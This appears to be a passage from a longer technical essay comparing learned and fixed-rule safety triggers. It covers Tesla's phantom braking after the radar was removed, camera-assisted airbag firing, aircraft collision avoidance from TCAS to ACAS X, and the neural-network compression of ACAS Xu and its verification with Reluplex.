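A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) that is 50 metres behind one travelling at 20 metres per second closes the gap at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is five seconds. A simple fixed-rule trigger might sound a warning when this time falls below three seconds and brake when it falls below one and a half. Such a rule depends on accurate measurements of distance and speed.

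Radar measures distance and closing speed directly. It sends out radio waves and times the echo to get the distance. It gets the closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency, the same effect that raises the pitch of an approaching siren.

A camera records a flat image, so software has to infer distance. It can do this by comparing the views from two cameras, but Tesla's forward cameras are too close together for that, says Kilian Weinberger, a Cornell computer scientist quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. He thinks Tesla probably trains a network on huge numbers of images to estimate distance from visual cues. Leaf Jiang, whose company sells the two-camera method, points out that an adult 50 metres away and a child 25 metres away can look alike to such a system.

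Software can estimate the time to collision without knowing the distance, by dividing an object's size in the image by its rate of growth. But distant objects grow very slowly. A car that is 100 metres ahead and 30 pixels wide, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second, grows by 1%, or about 0.3 pixels, in a tenth of a second. An error of that size in locating the car's edges could make a car that is keeping its distance seem to be approaching at 10 metres per second. Averaging over many frames reduces the error but takes time.

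Detecting an object that isn't there causes a larger error. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the software classifies a shadow 60 metres ahead as a stationary obstacle, it will correctly divide distance by speed and get a time to collision of two seconds, even though there is nothing to hit.

### Why Tesla removed the radar

Radar also produces false obstacles. *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on a talk by Karpathy posted on HackMD, reports that manhole covers can return a stronger echo than the car ahead, and that bridges had often made Autopilot slow down needlessly. According to the notes, Tesla dropped radar mainly because it falsely triggered emergency braking.

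Musk argued that cameras deliver far more data per second than radar. "As vision processing gets better, it just leaves radar far behind", he wrote in an April 2021 post that appears in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*. More data does not necessarily make up for the lack of a direct measurement, but a radar that often registers bridges as obstacles also has drawbacks.

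Tesla announced that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar starting with May 2021 deliveries, according to Electrek. At first, Tesla limited their automatic steering to 75 mph and imposed a longer minimum following distance, The Driven reports. The longer distance was a sensible precaution because it gave the software more time to correct a bad estimate.

Karpathy said in June 2021 that the camera-only system significantly outperformed the old combination of cameras and radar. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla had trained it on 1.5 petabytes of video, about a million ten-second clips containing six billion labelled objects. Radar readings had helped to produce the labels, so the network learned to estimate distance and speed with the help of radar, then had to estimate both without it.

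### The NHTSA investigation

In late 2021 drivers began to complain to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, about what became known as phantom braking. Total complaints rose from 99 at the end of the year to 314 by 16 February 2022, when NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22002, into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) gives the findings.

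In the typical complaint, a car using adaptive cruise control at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds although the lane ahead was empty. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about a third of g, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and no car stopped completely or left its lane.

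NHTSA counted 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, or about one for every 27 cars. The regulator had received 1,182 complaints directly and Tesla had 25,731 on file, so the public complaints alone would have understated the total by a factor of more than twenty. None of the reports involved a crash or an injury.

NHTSA was cautious about the cause. It found that Tesla's data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The timing only loosely supports that explanation. The first cars without radar reached customers in May 2021, but complaints began to climb in November. By then more of these cars were on the road, which could explain the delay, but a software update could also have caused the rise. NHTSA also noted that complaints tended to arrive around the time of a recall, the opening of its own investigation and news reports about the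 problem.

The fall in complaints is just as hard to interpret. Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected slowing in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, with 3 in the first part of 2026. The updates probably helped, and it is hard to explain so steep a drop only by drivers losing interest in reporting. But publicity also faded, and drivers who had got used to the problem may have stopped reporting it.

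NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Sudden braking mainly endangers the driver behind, and NHTSA found that the gap to the following vehicle had not shrunk enough to cause a collision.

A better comparison would use the 2021 model year, which includes cars built before and after Tesla removed the radar. Tesla could have counted false slowdowns per million miles in both groups. NHTSA's closing report doesn't separate the reports by group. Without those rates, the removal of radar is a likely contributor to the problem but not an established cause.

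### Losing an independent measurement

Tesla's cars with radar already relied on learned models, so removing the radar in 2021 did not replace a fixed rule with a learned model. Karpathy told investors in 2018 that the AI team trained the neural networks that analysed images from all of Autopilot's cameras, according to a transcript quoted on the forum Tesla Motors Club. The cars mainly lost a measurement whose errors had different causes from the cameras' errors. For example, a shadow that a camera mistakes for an obstacle returns no radar echo, and a manhole cover that reflects radar doesn't look like a car to a camera.

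The value of that difference is easy to calculate if the errors are independent. Suppose the cameras produce a false obstacle in one scene in 10,000 and the radar in one in 1,000. A car that brakes only when both agree would brake falsely in one scene in ten million. But it would also miss more real obstacles. If the cameras miss 1% of them and the radar misses 2%, the car would miss about 3%. Marc Pollefeys, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, told IEEE Spectrum, in support of redundancy, that three different sensors are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

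Two sensors may not fail independently, though. A bridge may give a strong radar echo and cast a dark shadow at the same spot, so that the radar and camera fail together. Designers also have to choose what happens when the two disagree, and a bad choice can make two sensors worse than one. For airbags, Tesla instead kept the crash sensors and added a camera prediction.

### Emergency braking with and without radar

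NHTSA stated that the phantom braking was distinct from automatic emergency braking, which acts when a crash is imminent. The reported slowing happened only with cruise control or Autopilot engaged, whereas emergency braking monitors the road all the time and comes with visible and audible warnings.

The removal of radar also raised doubts about this function. In May 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, withdrew its top safety award from the new cars until it could test them (Fortune, 2021). It later gave a Model 3 without radar the same ratings as one with radar, Superior (the highest) for avoiding other vehicles and Advanced (the next one down) for avoiding pedestrians. "The performance seems to be similar for both systems", David Aylor of the IIHS says in Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award*.

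This is the only controlled comparison in either the wiper or the braking case, and the learned replacement matched the older system. However, the tests measure whether the car brakes for a vehicle or pedestrian that is there. They don't score unnecessary braking, so a car that also braked for shadows could earn the same ratings. The ratings are also coarse, so two cars with the same grade may not perform equally.

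Other makers' systems have also braked without cause. NHTSA investigated inadvertent emergency braking from September 2023 to December 2024 (PE23017), and its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 69 complaints for that investigation. That figure can't be compared with Tesla's without the number of cars involved. The complaints do show that false braking is a general problem with such triggers, and that a Tesla with radar would be an imperfect standard.

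The opposite error, failing to react to a vehicle that is there, is more dangerous. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for case PE24031 describes an investigation into this error in Tesla's self-driving software when glare, dust or other conditions impair the cameras. The regulator identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million cars. The software is supposed to detect when its cameras are working poorly and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed it gave no warning until immediately before the impact, if at all. In several, it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla judged that an improved version of the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

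In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage of its process. Nine crashes are few for so many cars, but the regulator thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Radio waves pass through dust and fog far better than light does, and glare from a low sun does not affect them, so radar might have helped in some of these crashes. NHTSA did not compare the cars with similar ones that still used radar, and it is not known how many crashes radar would have prevented.

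## Airbag firing: crash sensors with a camera prediction added

When Tesla added its cameras to the airbag system in September 2025, it kept the existing crash sensors. It had instead replaced the rain sensor in its wiper system with cameras. Airbags leave less room for error than wipers because the system has a few hundredths of a second to act, can act only once, and can hurt people by firing as well as by failing to fire.

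### What the crash sensors measure

The main sensor is an accelerometer, a chip that measures how quickly the car is slowing down. *Car airbag system*, by the parts maker HELLA, gives a firing limit of roughly 3–5 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Hard braking on a dry road produces only about 1 g, but a deep pothole can exceed the limit for an instant. Controllers therefore also check how the deceleration changes over time. In the system described in Workshop Manuals' *Vauxhall Workshop Repair Guides*, a microprocessor compares these changes with curves stored in the control unit.

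Suppose, as a simplified example with invented limits, that the software starts counting when deceleration passes 4 g and fires the airbag if the car loses 1 metre per second of speed within the next 20 milliseconds. Braking at 1 g never starts the count. A pothole that causes 20 g for 3 milliseconds starts it but slows the car by only about 0.6 metres per second, so the airbag doesn't fire. A crash that slows the car at a steady 10 g fires the airbag after about 10 milliseconds. Carmakers generally keep their real limits secret, but an engineer who has them can do the same calculation for a particular car.

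Designers choose the limits that determine which events fire the airbag. According to *Airbags*, a chapter of Tesla's Model Y manual, front airbags should not ordinarily inflate when the car brakes heavily, hits a pothole or is struck from behind. They may also not inflate in a minor frontal collision or when the car slides under a taller vehicle. Sliding under a taller vehicle can be deadly because the stiff front of the car may pass beneath it, and the sensors may register little until the taller vehicle reaches the windscreen.

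### The safing sensor

In most systems, the main sensor can't fire the airbag unless a second one, the safing sensor, also detects the crash. HELLA describes the safing sensor as wired in series with the front sensors, so the firing signal has to pass through both.

Liberman (2014), in *System and Method for Safing and Monitoring a Plurality of Vehicle Sensors*, an Analog Devices patent, argues that the safing sensor only has to show that the main sensor's reading is plausible, so the two readings need not match. The main sensor might measure up to 125 g, while a cheaper sensor already in the car for stability control has a range of a few g. The cheaper sensor would reach its maximum in a crash, which is enough to confirm that something happened. Liberman also suggests putting the two sensors on separate power circuits or circuit boards, so that one broken part can't affect both.

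A safing sensor protects mainly against faulty execution, such as a broken accelerometer that signals a crash in a parked car. It protects much less against a specification error, such as limits that are wrong for a certain kind of pothole, because the jolt is real and both sensors will register it.

### Firing too late, too early or for nothing

According to Work Truck's *Occupant Safety Systems Moving Beyond Air Bags and Seat Belts*, in a standard 30 mph barrier crash the airbag should be full about 50 milliseconds after contact, by which time the occupant has moved about 5 centimetres forward. Inflation takes 30 of those milliseconds, which leaves 20 for the sensors and software.

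At a steady deceleration, the distance an unbelted person travels grows with the square of the time. If the airbag filled 70 milliseconds late, the 5 centimetres would become about 29. NHTSA recommends at least 25 centimetres between the chest and the airbag, and a person sitting at that distance would already have reached it. *A Critique of Single Point Sensing*, an engineering paper on cars with one crash sensor in the cabin, warns that in some real crashes the sensor may trigger the airbag late, when an unbelted occupant is already resting against it. An airbag must inflate violently to be ready in time, and it can injure anyone who touches it while it is still filling. By 1998 injuries and deaths from airbags had become common enough for NHTSA to ask NASA for help, which led to Phen, Dowdy and colleagues' *Advanced Air Bag Technology Assessment* (1998).

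A needless firing can also injure people or cause a crash. Liberman considers preventing one as important as firing on time, because an inflated airbag can interfere with steering. Needless firings can also happen in cars with no camera prediction. In July 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition about airbags that inflate while the car is moving (*Inadvertent Deployment of Air Bags*, 2026). The petition covers 806,963 Honda Odyssey minivans from the 2011 to 2017 model years. NHTSA had one report of such an incident at that point, so the size of the problem is unknown.

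An airbag could also fire too early. It starts to deflate after it inflates, so that it cushions the occupant gradually. If it fired 70 milliseconds before contact, it would be full 30 milliseconds later, about 90 milliseconds sooner than the standard crash requires, and its designers would have to keep it firm for that extra time.

### Tesla's camera prediction

Tesla announced its "Frontal Airbag System Enhancement" in the release notes for software version 2025.32.3, which came out on 2 September 2025 according to Tessie's *Version 2025.32.3* (2025). Tesla said the feature let the front airbags begin to inflate earlier. The cameras estimate the type, timing and severity of an impact (Nedelea, *Teslas Will Now Deploy Their Airbags Before Crashes Happen Thanks To Cameras*), and the car sends these estimates to the restraint system before the crash sensors have anything to measure.

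The feature got little attention outside the Tesla press until May 2026, when Tesla published a video and said that restraints could act up to 70 milliseconds earlier. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Vision Can Prepare Airbags Before A Crash Even Starts* reproduces a 9 May post in which Musk wrote that Tesla's system "deploys airbags before impact". In September 2025, however, Tesla had said that airbags "do not deploy based on Tesla Vision alone" and that the camera information makes them deploy faster "when an impact occurs". *Tesla ups safety across its fleet with Vision tech* (Akhtar, 2025) quotes that statement in full.

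Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because an airbag that needs the crash sensors to register an impact can't fire before one. Tesla could have changed the software between the two statements, but Nedelea searched several months of update logs and found no airbag change other than the one from September 2025. Nedelea also reports that the final decision still depends on the impact sensors, and Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Tesla AI Vision Deploys Airbags 'Before Impact'* reports that full deployment still needs physical confirmation. Tesla's wording is therefore the better guide, and Musk's is probably a loose description of the same system.

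In the barrier crash at 30 mph, the sensors and software have only about 20 milliseconds, so a faster decision after contact can't save more than that. Tesla's maximum of 70 milliseconds may come from crashes that build up slowly, in which the sensors take much longer to reach their limits. It may also include time saved on the seat belts. An earlier Tesla update used the cameras to tighten the belts before a crash, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Newest Safety Enhancement*. Unlike an airbag, a belt can safely activate before contact.

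Reports differ on which cars have the feature. Teslarati's *Tesla is upgrading airbag safety through a crazy software update* described it as limited to the Model Y, while Tesla Magz's *Tesla says OTA update lets airbags deploy before a frontal crash* lists newer cars of all four main models. The manual doesn't resolve this because its airbag chapter covers only impact sensors and doesn't mention the cameras.

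### Requiring both detectors or accepting either

Suppose a car has two detectors, crash sensors and a camera, and each fires falsely in 1% of non-crash events and misses 2% of real crashes. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

Requiring both detectors to signal a crash has the same effect as requiring cameras and radar to agree before a car brakes. False firings fall to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, but missed crashes rise to 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. If either detector can fire the airbag, missed crashes fall to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, because both detectors must miss, and false firings rise to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%, because one false signal is enough.

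Out of 100,000 jolts and near misses, 100 of which are real crashes, the results would be:

| Arrangement | False firings | Crashes missed |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 999 | 2 |
| Both must signal | 10 | 4 |
| Either can fire | 1,988 | almost none |

The rates in this example are far too high for a real airbag, but the pattern holds at lower rates. Harmless events vastly outnumber crashes in driving, so requiring both the crash sensors and the camera prediction before firing prevents far more false firings (989 here) than it adds missed crashes (two). But a missed crash can be much worse than a needless firing.

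### When the errors have a common cause

The 0.01% figure holds only if the two detectors err independently. If one in ten of the camera's false alarms coincided with a false alarm from the crash sensors, the system that requires both would fire falsely 0.1% of the time, ten times the calculated rate. If the two detectors always erred together, either arrangement would perform like one detector alone.

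Cameras and accelerometers are likely to err independently because they measure different things. A shadow that the software mistakes for an obstacle, as may have happened in Tesla's phantom braking, doesn't jolt the car, and a pothole doesn't look like an oncoming lorry. Two accelerometers are less independent because the same jolt reaches both. But some situations could produce false alarms from a camera and an accelerometer together. If a driver swerves to avoid an oncoming car and mounts the kerb, the camera system may well predict a collision just as the wheels deliver a sharp jolt, even if there is no crash.

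Shared hardware can also make the crash sensors and the camera prediction fail together. Nebula's *Tesla patents car system that merges airbag controls with main computer* describes a design that puts the airbag module inside the car's main computer, where the two share sensors and wiring. Liberman instead recommends keeping the sensors separate. The patent doesn't show that Tesla builds its cars this way, but if Tesla does, an electrical fault could disable the airbag's sensors and the camera software at once.

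### Lowering the limit instead of voting

Tesla seems to use neither of these arrangements. The video *Tesla Rolls Out New Vision-Based Safety System in New Vehicles* relays an explanation by the Cybertruck engineer Wes Morrill. Filters on the impact sensors normally keep potholes and rough roads from setting off the airbags, and when the cameras detect an imminent crash, the system relaxes those filters so it can respond sooner. This account is second-hand, but it fits Tesla's statement that the cameras never fire the airbags alone.

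In the simplified rule above, a camera prediction might lower the limit from 1 metre per second to 0.5. The airbag would then fire about 5 milliseconds into the 10 g crash instead of 10 milliseconds. The pothole that slowed the car by 0.6 metres per second would also fire it, but only if the camera wrongly predicted a crash at the same moment.

To compare this with the other arrangements, suppose the lowered limit alone would fire falsely 5% of the time and miss 0.5% of crashes, against 1% and 2% for the normal limit. The camera still has its own 1% and 2% error rates, independent of the sensors' errors. The combined rates are:

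false firings = 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% = 1.04%

missed crashes = 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 2% = 0.53%

Both figures fall between those for requiring both detectors to signal a crash and those for accepting a signal from either. Compared with the sensors at their normal limit, the system misses about a quarter as many crashes and fires falsely only slightly more often.

The arrangement is even more useful when the camera fails badly. A system that required both detectors would never fire if glare blinded the camera, and one that accepted either would fire at once if a software fault made the camera predict a crash all the time. With a lowered limit, a blind camera leaves the ordinary crash sensors with their 2% miss rate, and a camera that constantly predicts crashes leaves sensors with a 5% false firing rate. The camera cannot push the system's miss rate or false firing rate above these figures,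 whether or not its errors are independent of the sensors' errors. Engineers can measure both rates by testing the sensors at each limit, without understanding the neural network. The protection depends on the lowered limit, though, which Tesla does not appear to have published.

A still more cautious design uses the camera only to prepare the restraints, for instance by tightening the belts, and leaves the airbag's firing limits unchanged. A false prediction then only tightens the belts, but the airbag doesn't fire any sooner in a real crash.

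### What Tesla has measured

Tesla's evidence comes from its own crash tests, simulations and records of real accidents. Morrill wrote in May 2026 that every dot on a chart of the data was "an actual crash from the fleet" and that engineers could replay the crashes in simulation to measure the forces on the body (post on the site traeai). Real crashes are more varied than the ones regulators stage, so it is sensible to use them to choose when the airbags fire. But a collection of crashes can't show how often the system would fire when there is no crash.

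Critics worried from the start that the cameras would cause false alarms. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla update 2025.32.3* cited the wipers and phantom braking as reasons to expect them, and Notebookcheck's *Model Y will inflate airbags ahead of collision* warned of a fast-approaching object that isn't on a collision course. The comparison with phantom braking is only partly fair. At 67 mph, a car covers about 2 metres in 70 milliseconds, so the software has to assess something almost touching the bumper, not a shadow 60 metres away. Predicting how hard the impact will be is more difficult, because an empty cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size can look alike, though the crash sensors can distinguish them on contact.

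There appears to be no independent measurement of the benefit, and no count of false firings to which the cameras contributed. Crash ratings are unlikely to supply this data, because Tesla describes the improvement as going beyond what a five-star rating measures (Tesla North, *70 Milliseconds*, 2026).

Tesla could measure false firings without endangering anyone by running the camera prediction in cars whose airbags still use the normal limits. It could then count the potholes, kerbs and near misses in which the lowered limit would have fired the airbag. For an investigator looking into a single firing, the most important evidence is the data in the control unit's memory. Bosch's *Integrated safety unit* describes a control unit that stores data from just before and after a crash. In a car with Tesla's feature, that record would also have to include the camera's prediction and the limit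 in force at the time, or nobody could tell whether the airbag would have fired without the camera.

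## Aircraft collision warnings: TCAS, ACAS X and neural-network versions

Regulators publish the main limits for aircraft collision warnings, which makes these systems easier to examine than Tesla's airbag system. Tesla has not published its limits, so outsiders cannot check what the cameras change. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), a fixed-rule trigger that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. Its successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a table computed in advance. The table for drones was too big for existing aircraft computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it and then tried to prove that the networks were safe.

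### The TCAS II rule

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to determine their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, known as tau. It also divides the difference in altitude by the vertical closing speed to estimate when the two aircraft will be at the same height. It issues an alert only if both times are below their limits or the aircraft are already very close. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, and a resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or restrict their vertical speed.

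The limits depend on altitude. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), a circular from the American aviation regulator, lists them:

| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Resolution advisory at any closing speed if within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 0.20 nautical miles |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.35 nautical miles |
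| 5,000–10,000 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.55 nautical miles |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.80 nautical miles |
| Above 20,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 1.10 nautical miles |

Suppose two aircraft at 8,000 feet are closing at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. The traffic advisory comes when they are 5.3 miles apart and the resolution advisory at 3.3 miles. The last column covers aircraft that are closing slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have a tau of 90 seconds, so a rule based only on time would not issue an alert.

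### Needless alerts and tangled logic

TCAS often warns pilots who are in no danger. An aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another 1,250 feet above it would reach the same altitude in 25 seconds. At 8,000 feet, that is short enough to trigger a resolution advisory if the time until they meet horizontally is also short. But air traffic control may have told the climbing pilot to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and TCAS has no information about that instruction. Such level-offs are the main cause of unwanted resolution advisories in Europe, according to the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*.

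The FAA's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014) concluded that TCAS "works as intended" but alerts during many normal, safe operations. These unnecessary alerts are a specification error. Engineers can reduce them by lowering the alert thresholds, but pilots then get less warning of a real collision.

Engineers have also added many exceptions to the TCAS logic over the years. Version 7.0, for example, can delay an advisory to a level aircraft to see whether a climbing one levels off. A TCAS II booklet on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, describes "numerous special conditions" spread throughout the logic. Kochenderfer (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, found that engineers had hand-crafted the logic over many years and that nobody could any longer justify some of its rules. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an expert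 who said that only "a small set of people" understand the code well enough to improve it.

TCAS is still a fixed-rule trigger, and an investigator with the specification can work through a single encounter step by step. Foreseeing how a change to one condition will affect all the other encounters is much harder. A rule with one limit is easy to predict, but it becomes less predictable as exceptions are added.

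### ACAS X: a table from an optimisation

ACAS X replaces the hand-written limits with a calculation. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how an encounter can develop, which allows for imprecise sensors and for pilots who respond late or not at all. They also assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, with a far larger penalty for a near mid-air collision than for an alert.

A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, using a method called dynamic programming. For every possible situation one second earlier, it calculates the average cost of each possible advisory, weighting each outcome by its probability. It records those costs, then repeats the calculation for the second before that, and so on.

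Suppose, with invented figures, that a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. In one situation, the chance of a near collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.05% with one. The average penalty is then 50 for silence and 5 + 10 = 15 for an alert, so the table entry is an alert. In a second situation, the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%. The average penalty is 5 for silence and 1 + 10 = 11 for an alert, so the table entry is silence. The designers set no time or distance limit for alerts. To reduce alerts, they can raise the alert penalty and run the calculation again.

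ACAS X's table comes from optimisation rather than from past encounters in which someone labelled the right answer, so it avoids the label problems of the sepsis, welfare and banking models. It depends on the designers' model and the penalties they set, and an error in either would carry over into the table. The magazine Aerospace America reports that the developers drew on concepts from artificial intelligence, which may explain why people sometimes describe ACAS X as a learning system.

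In the aircraft, the software looks up the costs for the current situation in a table, adjusts them with further calculations and selects the advisory with the lowest cost. An auditor can read any entry in the table, but each entry comes from a long calculation, and no written limit explains it.

### How ACAS X compared with TCAS

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, a study of simulated encounters, found that ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, had several benefits over TCAS II version 7.1.

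The FAA says that ACAS Xa issues fewer resolution advisories than TCAS II while reducing collision risk by an equivalent amount. But conventional simulations often underestimate the risk of near collision compared with simulations that randomly vary sensor errors and pilots' responses, and they underestimate it more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. The evidence that ACAS Xa issues fewer alerts therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it is safer.

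Flight tests show that the equipment works in the air, but they include too few encounters to measure collision risk. The FAA flew ACAS Xa to validate years of simulation, and in 2014 engineers successfully tested ACAS Xu, the version for drones, on NASA's Ikhana aircraft. In one set of ACAS Xu simulations, about 1.5 encounters in 10,000 ended in a near collision. At that rate, even 1,000 test encounters would probably produce none.

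The FAA now permits the use of ACAS Xa, a trigger whose limits nobody wrote by hand, in American airspace. ACAS Xa is not a learned trigger. The neural networks came from an attempt to fit its drone version into smaller computers.

### Compressing the drone table

ACAS Xu gives one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It chooses among them using a table with seven inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The original table needed hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). After engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it still held five scores for each of 120 million situations and took up more than 2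 GB. Older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to output the five advisory scores for any situation. Because the task was to reproduce the table, they could train on every entry, and every label was correct by definition. In many situations the top two scores are close, so a small error could change the advice. They therefore penalised the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or another one too high. With this penalty, the network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, against 72–74% with an ordinary penalty.

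The network was 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. It gave different advice from the table in 2.02% of the 120 million situations. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it still had fewer near collisions than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 against 1.55. One reason is that the table rounds each situation to the nearest stored one, while the network gives a smooth estimate between them.

It was also fifty times slower. Julian and colleagues therefore split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. That removed the delay but made the system less safe at first. They compared the networks with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters:

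| | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Chance of an alert | 67% | 57% | 65% |
| Chance that the advice reverses direction | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Chance of a premature "clear of conflict" | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The first networks had 25% more near collisions than the table, although plots of their advice looked much like the table's. Julian and colleagues traced the problem to an abrupt penalty in the table for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass close to each other. The networks smoothed out this sudden change in score, which also made their scores less accurate elsewhere. They took the penalty out of the training data and applied it afterwards with a formula.

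The other cause was the adjustment that the aircraft's software makes to the scores. Training had widened the gaps between the best advisory's score and the others, so the adjustments changed the advice less often than they should have. The researchers retrained the networks to match the table's advice after adjustment.

The final networks roughly matched the table on near collisions, with a gap of 1.47 to 1.45 that could be due to chance. They reversed direction somewhat more often and gave fewer premature all-clears. The learned version was therefore about as good as the original in simulation, but only after the researchers compared the two, found a loss of safety and repaired it.

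### Reluplex: searching for a violation

Simulation covers only a sample of situations, so a network could still give dangerous advice in one that nobody tested. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a tool that can rule this out for a written property, such as "never report clear of conflict when an intruder is close and approaching head-on". The tool searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those between the table's entries.

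The method uses the simple structure of these networks. Each internal node is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the on or off state of every node is known, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic.

Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 3 and two nodes:

a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, 2 − x)

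output = a + b

To prove that the output never exceeds 2, consider the four combinations:

- If both nodes are on, the output is (x − 1) + (2 − x) = 1.
- If only a is on, the output is x − 1, which is at most 2.
- If only b is on, the output is 2 − x, which is at most 2.
- Both nodes cannot be off, because x would have to be at most 1 and at least 2.

In a network with two ReLU nodes, four short checks, one for each combination of active and inactive nodes, cover infinitely many inputs. Each additional node doubles the number of combinations, so each ACAS Xu network, with 300 nodes, has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

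Reluplex avoids splitting the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for most nodes. It starts with the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities, and temporarily lets a node's output disagree with its input. It then repairs the disagreements one at a time, and splits a node into the two cases only after repairing it five times. It also calculates how large or small each node's input can be, which often shows that the node must be on or off. After the tool had split about 10% of the nodes, these limits frequently settled all the others.

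### What Reluplex proved, and where it found a fault

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 networks:

| Property, in brief | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| Intruder dead ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Held for all |
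| Intruder dead ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Held for all |
| Four properties about specific advice, such as "strong right" for a near intruder from the left | 1 each | All held |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed |

The last row shows the important failure, which involves an intruder behind the drone, flying in almost the same direction, with 100 seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network gave advice other than expected, in disagreement with the lookup table. There had already been signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network.

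The 35 failures in the second row arose because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so "clear" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged these failures acceptable, which would mean that the written property was too strict. They may be right, but engineers who excuse failures after seeing them need an independent reason.

A proved property may also cover very few situations. The property about an approaching intruder applies only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and closing speeds of at least 1,940 feet a second. Aircraft at the same height would meet in less than a second, too late for a turn to help. The proof rules out an absurd answer but does not show whether the network warned the drone in time.

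Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that Reluplex's results were not strictly guaranteed, because it used rounded arithmetic for speed, although it monitored the rounding errors.

A network can also satisfy every property about single pieces of advice and still steer a drone into a collision through a sequence of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the network and the moving aircraft together, working backwards from collisions, and found that the network's advice could lead to them. The result applies to an early prototype, but it shows why the ten properties were not enough to establish safety.

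### The hybrid: use the network only where it agrees

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), engineers from Airbus and partner organisations proposed keeping the part of the table that covers the places where the network might be wrong, rather than trying to make the network right everywhere.

They divided the possible situations into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. To keep the task manageable, they fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. For each box, they checked whether every advisory the network could give there also appears in the table at one of the box's corners. A fast tool checked the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower exact tools, including Reluplex, took two to three days for the rest.

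The aircraft's software would carry the networks, a list of the boxes that failed the check, and the table entries for those boxes. For each advisory, it would first see whether the situation fell in a listed box, then use the table if it did and the network if it didn't.

This fallback is unusually strong because engineers have already identified the situations in which the network may be wrong, so the software only has to look them up.

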